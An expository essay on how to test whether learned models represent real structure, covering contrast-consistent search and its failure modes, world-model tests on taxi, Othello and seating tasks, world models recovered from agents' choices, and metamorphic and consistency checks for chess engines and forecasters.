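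The links between a construct and observation don't have to be perfect. People first had an idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands in rough agreement with this feeling, that different observers agree better about the mercury, and that it gives more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points. We now trust the thermometer over our skin. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. We could likewise come to trust $Z$ over the grower's judgement of the plants if it predicted the harvest better.

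When a network makes a wrong prediction, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which. Successful predictions about very different things are stronger evidence than the same number of similar ones, because a rival interpretation is less likely to explain them all. A network with few links leaves its constructs vague. The network around $Z$ has only two links, so many different quantities could take $Z$'s place. Sparse networks are also common in psychology. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

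### A consistency condition that any feature satisfies

Machine learning researchers encountered a version of Newman's objection when they tried to extract knowledge from a language model without using any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

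CCS turns each yes-or-no question $q$ into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The language model processes both, and the method adjusts the resulting activations to remove most of the difference due to the final word. A probe, which is a small function trained on the activations, then gives each text a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the probe with the lowest total loss over all questions, where the loss for one question is

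$$\underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers add up to one. A probe could meet this condition by giving 0.5 to everything, and the confidence term prevents that.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. For any function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, the probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h(q)$.

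The proof is by substitution. The consistency term becomes $[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term becomes $\min\{h(q),\,1 - h(q)\}^2$, which is also zero because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is always 0. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. For example, $h$ could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. The probe would then give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and the reverse for "Are cats reptiles?", which has 15. Its loss would be zero on both questions, even though its outputs depend only on the number of letters.

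A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. For any probe and any desired set of answers, replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ for both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one leaves the loss unchanged, if the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. So a probe that answers every question correctly has the same loss as its flipped version, which answers every question wrongly. Even if CCS finds truth, determining which answers mean "true" requires outside information.

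These theorems show that arbitrary probes with optimal loss exist, but not that training will find them. An actual CCS probe can only take a weighted sum of activations and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1, so it may be able to produce only a few patterns of answers. This limit plays the same role as the restriction to natural relations in the debate about Newman, and experiments are needed to test whether it is enough to exclude arbitrary probes.

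Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. With ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but it showed the same pattern when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

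Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the activations into clusters and adjusts each one separately to remove distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a more ambitious method, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from one another. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Coherence can therefore lead to useful answers when the most prominent pattern in the data is the one people want.

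Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another pattern is more prominent. They added a character to school mathematics problems who agreed with one of two proposed solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less, perhaps because these features are less prominent in the model. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. No method was reliable across their tests, and they warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct answers to compare with.

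The search for an algorithm inside a network is an even closer parallel to Newman's theorem. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains, a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment, which matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. How people use the network determines the alignment for inputs and outputs, but researchers have to discover the rest. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network if there is no limit on how complicated the matching functions can be. In experiments, alignments were nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

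### Anchors in inputs, outputs and actions

Newman's objection and the theorem about CCS both concern structures with too little to tie them down. To test a learned model by its relations, people therefore have to fix some of its terms independently, and the greenhouse shows why one such anchor is not enough. Suppose the grower weighs every harvest but has no record of the heating, so that $H$ could stand for any quantity at all. The equation for the harvest can then be turned round:

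$$H_t = \frac{Y_t - 20 - 0.5\,Y_{t-1}}{1.5}$$

Whatever the harvests are, this formula gives values of $H$ that make the model exactly right, so no harvest could count against the model. If the harvest falls from 70 kilograms to 58, for example, the formula gives $H = 2$. But if the grower also reads $H$ from the boiler's meter, a reading of 10 for that week would show that the model is wrong.

Even with records of both inputs and outputs, the grower cannot tell whether the heating affects the harvest. To find out, the grower also has to act, for example by turning up the heating in weeks chosen at random. If the harvest then rises as the equation implies, the model's arrow from heating to harvest represents a real effect in the greenhouse.

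It also matters which examples serve as anchors. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used prompts in which a character named Alice classified texts correctly by topic, except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. They used correct answers about the other topics to decide which end of each probe meant "true". Most probes did well on those topics, but almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. Labels for the other topics could not distinguish a probe that tracked the truth from one that tracked Alice's answers, because Alice was right about those topics. To tell them apart, a tester would need correct labels for texts about companies.

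Labels for easy cases can sometimes help with hard ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with limited supervision generalised reasonably well. Canavan and colleagues tested how well methods could rank safe computer commands above malicious ones when all or nearly all the training examples were safe. With a large language model, a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method without labels for the task itself exceeded 75%. With a smaller language model, the same approach reached only 67%. Labels are also hard to get for questions that people cannot answer, and Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

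The grower's model doesn't need an anchor for $Z$ itself as long as only the heating affects $Z$. But suppose the grower buries a thermometer and finds that soil temperature rises and falls with $Z$. The model would then have a new testable consequence. If $Z$ really is soil temperature, the harvest should also rise when strong sun warms the soil with the boiler off.

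## Recovering a model's relations from its behaviour

The tomato grower can read how $Z$ depends on the heating from the model's equations. Few learned models have equations that can be read this way. If the greenhouse model were a sealed program that took in a heating schedule and returned a forecast, the grower would have to work out its relations from its forecasts, by finding out which histories the program treats as the same situation and what it predicts will follow from each situation.

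### When two histories lead to the same state

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 gives an exact test of sameness. Picture a small town whose 16 corners form a four-by-four grid, with a street between each corner and its neighbours. A taxi starts at the south-west corner. Its history is the list of moves it has made so far, and a continuation is a list of moves it might make next. A continuation is legal if it keeps the taxi on the streets. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state exactly when every continuation is legal after both of them or after neither:

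$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \text{for every continuation } x:\ \ x \text{ is legal after } s_1 \Leftrightarrow x \text{ is legal after } s_2$$

East then north ends at the same corner as north then east, so no continuation can separate these two histories. East, east, north ends one corner further east, and some continuations show the difference:

| History | North | West, west | East, east |
|---|---|---|---|
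| East, north | legal | illegal | legal |
| North, east | legal | illegal | legal |
| East, east, north | legal | legal | illegal |

Someone who has never seen a map can fill in this table by asking which lists of moves are legal. With enough columns, the legal histories fall into 16 classes, one for each corner, and the illegal histories form one more. By the theorem, if the number of classes is finite, a machine called a deterministic finite automaton can reproduce the rules exactly with one state per class, but not with fewer states.

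All four moves are legal from both corners in the table, so looking one move ahead is not enough to tell the corners apart. It takes two moves west or two moves east.

### Sequence compression and sequence distinction

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this theorem into tests for models that produce sequences one token at a time. These models give each possible next token a probability instead of labelling it legal or illegal, so the researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

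Sequence compression measures whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The tester picks two such histories, draws 30 continuations from the model after the first, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The model fails if it rejects any of them. In the small town, a model would fail if it accepted "west, north" after "east, north" but not after "north, east".

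Sequence distinction measures whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. Let $T$ be the set of continuations that are really legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $M$ be the set that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Many members of these sets are redundant. "West, west, north" adds nothing if "west, west" already separates the histories. Write $\partial T$ and $\partial M$ for the sets without such redundant members. Then

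$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\partial T \cap M|}{|\partial T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\partial M \cap T|}{|\partial M|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

### Taxis, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues built routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one neural network on shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second on shortest routes through simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

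All three did very well by the usual measures. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly every time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then introduced detours by replacing the network's turn, with a fixed probability at each step, with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives percentages.

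| | Shortest routes | Routes through traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction: precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction: recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of detour | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of detour | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75% chance of detour | 0 | 0 | 74 |

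The team also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they mislabelled turns at random in correct routes, with errors as frequent as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

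The difference was even larger between two existing networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both produced only legal games when they chose every move themselves. But the championship network scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, while the synthetic network scored 98% and 100%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic network's.

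The remaining test asked language models about three people in three seats. A state here is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the highest compression score of the eight models, at 53%. The researchers tried only five further statements per pair, so these compression scores are, if anything, too high.

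### Why next-step accuracy missed the fault

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the whole structure right if it accepts exactly the legal next steps after every possible history. They also show that being almost right about next steps guarantees very little. They imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, but its distinction recall is zero because it has no information about the board.

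Manhattan has the same property to a lesser degree. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, sorted its intersections by their legal turns and got only 104 groups, so a network could choose legal turns by tracking the group and not the corner. When Vafa and colleagues ran the compression test with continuations one step long, the random-walk network scored 100%. With full-length continuations it scored 50%. Legal turns did not require the right map, just as accurate orbits did not require the right law of force in the planetary models of Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

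### How far to trust the two measures

The scores depend on the threshold for accepting a step. At a threshold of 10%, the random-walk network's compression falls to 16%, while its distinction recall stays at 100%. At one in a million, compression rises to 99% but recall falls to 11%. No threshold gives a perfect score on both, which supports the general finding. But at one in ten thousand, the network scores 79% on compression and 97% on recall, which indicates a much better map than the headline figure of 50% does.

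Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a network selects. They call a network sound if that move is legal after every legal history. To look for counterexamples, they had an adversary play chess against the network, choosing legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. None of their 24 networks was sound. One, trained in the standard way on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network rated most likely. That figure rose to 67% against random legal moves and 97% against the adversary. A test on typical sequences can therefore miss many failures, though these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, since few opponents play to provoke illegal moves.

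A failed compression test also does not show what went wrong. Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk taxi network's activations and found a faithful map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi as being next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then reached the destination in at least one trial, which is evidence that the network uses this information. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, the activations after both routes identified the same, correct intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test.

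The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can override it and produce an illegal turn. This happens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the cases when Beckmann and colleagues repeated the map-drawing test. Moving the destination further away, with the two starting routes unchanged, cut the compression score from 98% to 17%.

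So Vafa and colleagues were right that the network's routes do not fit Manhattan, but wrong to infer that it had failed to learn the map. The difference hardly matters to a passenger, because the route still includes a street that does not exist. It matters more to a developer, who could fix the position signal without teaching the network a new map. It also affects predictions of how often the network will fail in use, because a fault that occurs only on long rides, while the taxi is far from its destination, will rarely appear in a service that makes short trips.

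The language models in the seating test date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones do very well at related tasks. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), GPT-5 reached its goal every time in a medium-sized text grid, while GPT-5-mini never did. But reaching a goal is weak evidence of a coherent map, as the taxi networks show. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's chess position with the real one by the moves each allows, which is closer to the Myhill–Nerode idea.

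*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked current language models to write explicit world models of games. Of 134 world models that passed basic validity checks, only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the errors were more often added structure than missing structure. When the researchers repeated identical prompts with random sampling turned off, only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three runs. A language model's written account of a game may differ from how it would play, so this result complements the behavioural tests but does not replace them.

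### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Compression and distinction concern what can follow what, but in many settings the tester also needs to know how likely each outcome is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent reveal these probabilities. An agent here is any system that takes in a goal and a history and returns an action. The theorem assumes that:

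- the world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes;
- the agent always takes the same action when given the same goal and history;
- for every goal made of up to $n$ successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

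From the agent's choices alone, a tester can then compute an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and records its first action. Suppose an automatic controller runs the greenhouse, and its command to open the roof vent works 65% of the time because the motor sometimes jams. The grower does not know this figure. The grower gives the controller a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

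- switch on the lamp first, then try the vent ten times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- switch on the fan first, then try the vent ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

With $k=6$, the lamp option succeeds 49% of the time and the fan option 51%, so a perfect controller switches on the fan. With $k=7$, the lamp option succeeds 74% of the time, so the controller switches on the lamp. Its choice changes at 7 out of 10, which gives the grower an estimate of 0.7 without having to watch the vent.

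A controller with $\delta = 0.1$ might already choose the lamp at $k=6$, because 49% is within a tenth of 51%. The estimate would then be 0.6. A goal with ten tries has 21 subgoals, two for each try and one for the first action. The theorem limits the error to 0.16 for ten tries and to 0.016 for 1,000.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

Competence is the hardest assumption to check. To know that a controller comes close to the best achievable chance, someone has to know that chance, which depends on the probabilities the procedure is meant to recover. If the controller had wrongly learned that the vent opens 90% of the time, it would change its choice at $k=9$, and the grower would get an estimate of 0.9. Richens and colleagues note that the assumption can be weakened. If an agent merely does well according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. This reading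 is probably more useful to an auditor, who can then compare the recovered model with the world.

The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If a command causes an electrical fault once in 1,000 tries, the error limit for goals of 21 subgoals with $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.01, ten times the fault's probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard of competence without having learned that the fault exists.

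The result also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect one-step choices do not limit what the probabilities of an action's effects could be. For example, if every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

The paper's experiment tested a simpler version of the procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the estimates. The average error nevertheless fell to about 0.03 for the agents with the most training. For the agents with the least training, using goals with up to 600 subgoals reduced the error only from 0.17 to 0.16, presumably because the agents' own models were wrong. All these agents chose actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure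 can recover an existing model. It does not test the more surprising claim that agents built without a model must also contain one.

Later work relaxes several assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to worlds the agent sees only in part. The new proof also needs only simple goals that combine two alternatives, whereas the two options in the vent example together cover all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also treat partly hidden worlds, assuming the tester can reset the world and recreate earlier histories. They recover how observations follow one another, which suits a quantity like $Z$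 that nobody observes directly.

These theorems assume a world with fixed rules. A language model that books travel or edits software deals with websites and people that change from week to week, and its designers could not list the states of that environment in advance.

### Working without a reference world

Vafa and colleagues could score compression because they had a map of Manhattan and knew which routes met at the same corner. Their method also requires the true rules to form a finite automaton. Balogh and Jelasity drop that requirement, but their adversary still needs the rules of chess to pick legal moves and recognise illegal replies. *HalluWorld* (2026) likewise compares the answers of GPT-5.5 and other recent models with a reference world. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a greenhouse, a hospital or an economy.

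Testers can find out how a model divides up situations without a reference. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the L* algorithm, which builds a table like the one for the taxi by testing which sequences a system accepts. The algorithm groups histories whose rows agree, builds an automaton from the groups and then needs to check whether the automaton is correct. Testers cannot check this directly on a sealed program, so they approximate the answer by running more tests, as *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains. Two histories that look the same after a million tests may still differ on a longer, untested continuation. Even a perfect automaton would show only how the model divides up situations, not whether it does so correctly.

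The grower can still check individual cases in which the program treats two heating schedules as equivalent. Suppose the heating has long stood at 10 kilowatts. A week at 12 followed by a week at 10 brings $Z$ to 10.5, and so does a week at 10 followed by a week at 11. Even without seeing inside the program, the grower would notice that its later forecasts were identical after these two schedules, whatever heating came next. To find out whether the tomatoes also respond identically, the grower can run one schedule in each half of the greenhouse, then heat both halves alike and weigh the crops.

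## Consistency between answers to related questions

Comparing the sealed program's answers with one another takes seconds and can expose mistakes before anyone spends weeks growing tomatoes under two heating schedules. Suppose the program predicts a 40% chance that next week's harvest will exceed 70 kilograms and a 30% chance that it will exceed 60. Any harvest above 70 kilograms is also above 60, so the second chance cannot be smaller than the first, and at least one figure must be wrong.

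A consistency check pairs a relation $R$ between questions with a relation $S$ between answers, chosen so that the correct answers always stand in $S$ when the questions stand in $R$. A model $F$ passes the check on the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S\big(F(x_1), \dots, F(x_n)\big)$$

In the example, $R$ holds when the first event implies the second, and $S$ holds when the first probability is no larger than the second.

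Passing a consistency check proves much less about a model than failing one, because its answers to related questions can be consistent but wrong. Fluri and colleagues add that for most rules it is hard to prove that a model obeys them on every possible input.

A violation of a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule is true. Rules of logic and probability always hold, but a model that breaks the rule "more heating never reduces the harvest" might be right, since plants can overheat. Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold. Any violation of those rules is a real error, but this approach misses errors that looser rules would catch.

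### Programs whose correct output is unknown

The idea comes from software engineering, where testers often lack an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as a way round this "oracle problem". Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of a large number, but knows that the program must give the same result for that number and its negative. So the tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, runs the program again and compares the two results. Once someone has written down such a relation, a computer can apply it to millions of inputs. Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used the method.

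Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied metamorphic testing to language models. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language tasks, and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. In one test, the task was to determine whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. GPT-4's first answer, that the description left this open, was correct. When the researchers paraphrased the input, its answer changed to yes.

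On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests. The rate varied much more between relations than between models. If two people have a symmetrical relationship, such as siblings, swapping their names should not change the relationship a model reports. The models failed this test 6% of the time. If the relationship is asymmetrical, such as parent and child, swapping the names should reverse it. The models failed this test 80% of the time.

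Some of these failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and judged about 60% to be real. If the same share holds for the rest, the true failure rate was closer to 11% than 18%. A language model had written many of the altered inputs, and some alterations changed the meaning. The program that decided whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing also made mistakes. So even a sound relation can become unreliable when people automate it.

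The team also had correct labels for the original inputs. Comparing answers with these labels caught more faults than the metamorphic tests did, but the tests caught some that the comparison missed, because checking an answer against the original text's label can't reveal a mistake on the altered text. Terragni suggests rerunning such tests whenever a model or its prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate. False alarms are tolerable for this purpose as long as their rate stays about the same.

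### Chess, bail and the 100-metre record

Metamorphic testing usually saves testers the work of finding correct answers. Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to tasks where people cannot find the correct answers, including tasks a model may do better than anyone who could judge it.

Their clearest case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No expert can grade these ratings, but any beginner can see that some pairs of positions must have the same one:

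- a position without pawns or castling, and the same position after someone rotates or reflects the board;
- a position, and its mirror image with White's and Black's pieces exchanged;
- a position with only one legal move, and the position after that move;
- a position, and the position after the move that the engine itself recommends as best.

The last check does not quite fit the definition above, because the second question depends on the model's answer to the first. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a broader definition that covers such cases by allowing a single relation to include both inputs and outputs.

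Leela's answers were usually consistent. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of 200,000 artificial positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Exchanging the players' pieces changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions from real games. But the rare failures could be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to deliver checkmate.

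Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program that repeatedly altered and recombined positions to make Leela as inconsistent as possible. When run on the strongest version of the engine, the program found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. As models improve, testers will probably have to search for inconsistencies this way, because random questions will rarely reveal one.

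In the forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. For one check, they asked for the men's 100-metre world record in a series of future years, since the record cannot get slower. For another, they asked how likely two events $X$ and $Y$ were, and how likely each would be if the other happened. By Bayes' rule, $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ must equal $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the simple checks, with strong violations on 11% of negated questions compared with 53%. On Bayes' rule it hardly improved, with 59% compared with 69%. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness in the answers could explain less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrased questions.

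To test legal judgments, the team made ten altered copies of each of 1,560 criminal suspects' records, some with a better criminal record and some with a worse one. In about 5% of cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a copy with a worse record. The rule that a worse record should not help a suspect is a norm of justice, not a law of logic, but few people would dispute it. In another test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact to which it gave most weight reversed half of its findings of no violation. The researchers had to look inside the model to find that fact.

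### Ten checks on forecasts

Forecasting has since become the kind of task that Fluri and colleagues had in mind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for people with exceptional forecasting records.

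When professional forecasters were clearly more accurate than models, people could use the professionals' forecasts as a provisional standard for judging the models. That standard is lost once the two are equally accurate, and someone who must act now on a forecast for 2040 cannot wait for the outcome. A consistency check can be done without a better forecaster or a known outcome.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most systematic set of such checks. In the table, $F(P)$ is the probability that a forecaster gives to event $P$. $\neg P$ means that $P$ does not happen, $P \wedge Q$ means that both $P$ and $Q$ happen, $P \vee Q$ means that at least one of them happens, and $Q \mid P$ means that $Q$ happens given that $P$ does.

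| Check | Questions | Answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P$, $\neg P$ | $F(P) + F(\neg P) = 1$ |
| Paraphrase | $P$ and an equivalent $Q$ | $F(P) = F(Q)$ |
| Consequence | $P$ and a $Q$ that follows from it | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ |
| And-or | $P$, $Q$, $P \wedge Q$, $P \vee Q$ | $F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \vee Q) + F(P \wedge Q)$ |
| And | $P$, $Q$, $P \wedge Q$ | $\max(F(P) + F(Q) - 1,\, 0) \le F(P \wedge Q) \le \min(F(P), F(Q))$ |
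| Or | $P$, $Q$, $P \vee Q$ | $\max(F(P), F(Q)) \le F(P \vee Q) \le \min(1,\, F(P) + F(Q))$ |
| But | $P$, $\neg P \wedge Q$, $P \vee Q$ | $F(P \vee Q) = F(P) + F(\neg P \wedge Q)$ |
| Conditional | $P$, $Q \mid P$, $P \wedge Q$ | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \wedge Q)$ |
| Double conditional | $P$, $Q \mid P$, $R \mid (P \wedge Q)$, $P \wedge Q \wedge R$ | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P)\,F(R \mid P \wedge Q) = F(P \wedge Q \wedge R)$ |
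| Expected evidence | $P$, $Q$, $P \mid Q$, $P \mid \neg Q$ | $F(P) = F(P \mid Q)\,F(Q) + F(P \mid \neg Q)\,(1 - F(Q))$ |

For example, if a forecaster gives a cold snap a 30% chance, and a poor harvest an 80% chance if there is a cold snap, it must give a 24% chance to both happening.

### Putting a price on inconsistency

Real forecasts never satisfy such equations exactly, so testers need a measure of how badly a set of answers breaks them. The size of the gap is not enough, because the same gap can be more serious at some probabilities than at others. Suppose a forecaster gives one claim 50% and its negation 60%, and gives another claim 89% and its negation 1%. Both totals are ten points away from 100%. But in the second pair, the first answer implies an 11% chance that the claim is false, while the second puts that chance at 1%. This is a much more serious disagreement for anyone insuring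 against the claim being false.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it through arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit from mismatched prices. If a bookmaker buys and sells a 50-cent bet that pays a dollar if $P$ happens and a 60-cent bet that pays a dollar if it does not, a trader can sell the bookmaker both for $1.10 and will owe one dollar whatever happens. The trader could repeat this forever if prices were fixed, so the metric assumes that each trade moves the price. Someone who moves the price of a claim from $q$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log q$ if the claim turns out true and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-q)$ if it turns out false. The size of the violation, $V$, is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

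For negation, write $a = F(P)$ and $b = F(\neg P)$. The trader moves the two prices to a consistent pair, $p$ and $1-p$, and earns

$$2\log p - \log\big(a(1-b)\big) \ \text{ if } P, \qquad 2\log(1-p) - \log\big((1-a)\,b\big) \ \text{ if } \neg P$$

Raising $p$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{a(1-b)}}{\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}}$$

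and substituting this into either expression gives

$$V = -2\log\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big)$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, and $V = -2\log(\sqrt{0.2} + \sqrt{0.3}) \approx 0.01$. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 gives a $V$ of about 0.057, more than five times the threshold, while 0.5 and 0.51 gives about 0.0001. When the two answers are exactly consistent, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and the profit is zero.

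The researchers also used a second measure, the frequentist metric, which is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. These reports would differ slightly by chance, so the metric counts how many standard deviations separate the actual answers from consistent ones. The researchers set its threshold to match 400 simulations and 99% confidence, and nearly the same pairs fail this threshold as fail the other one.

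### Do more consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

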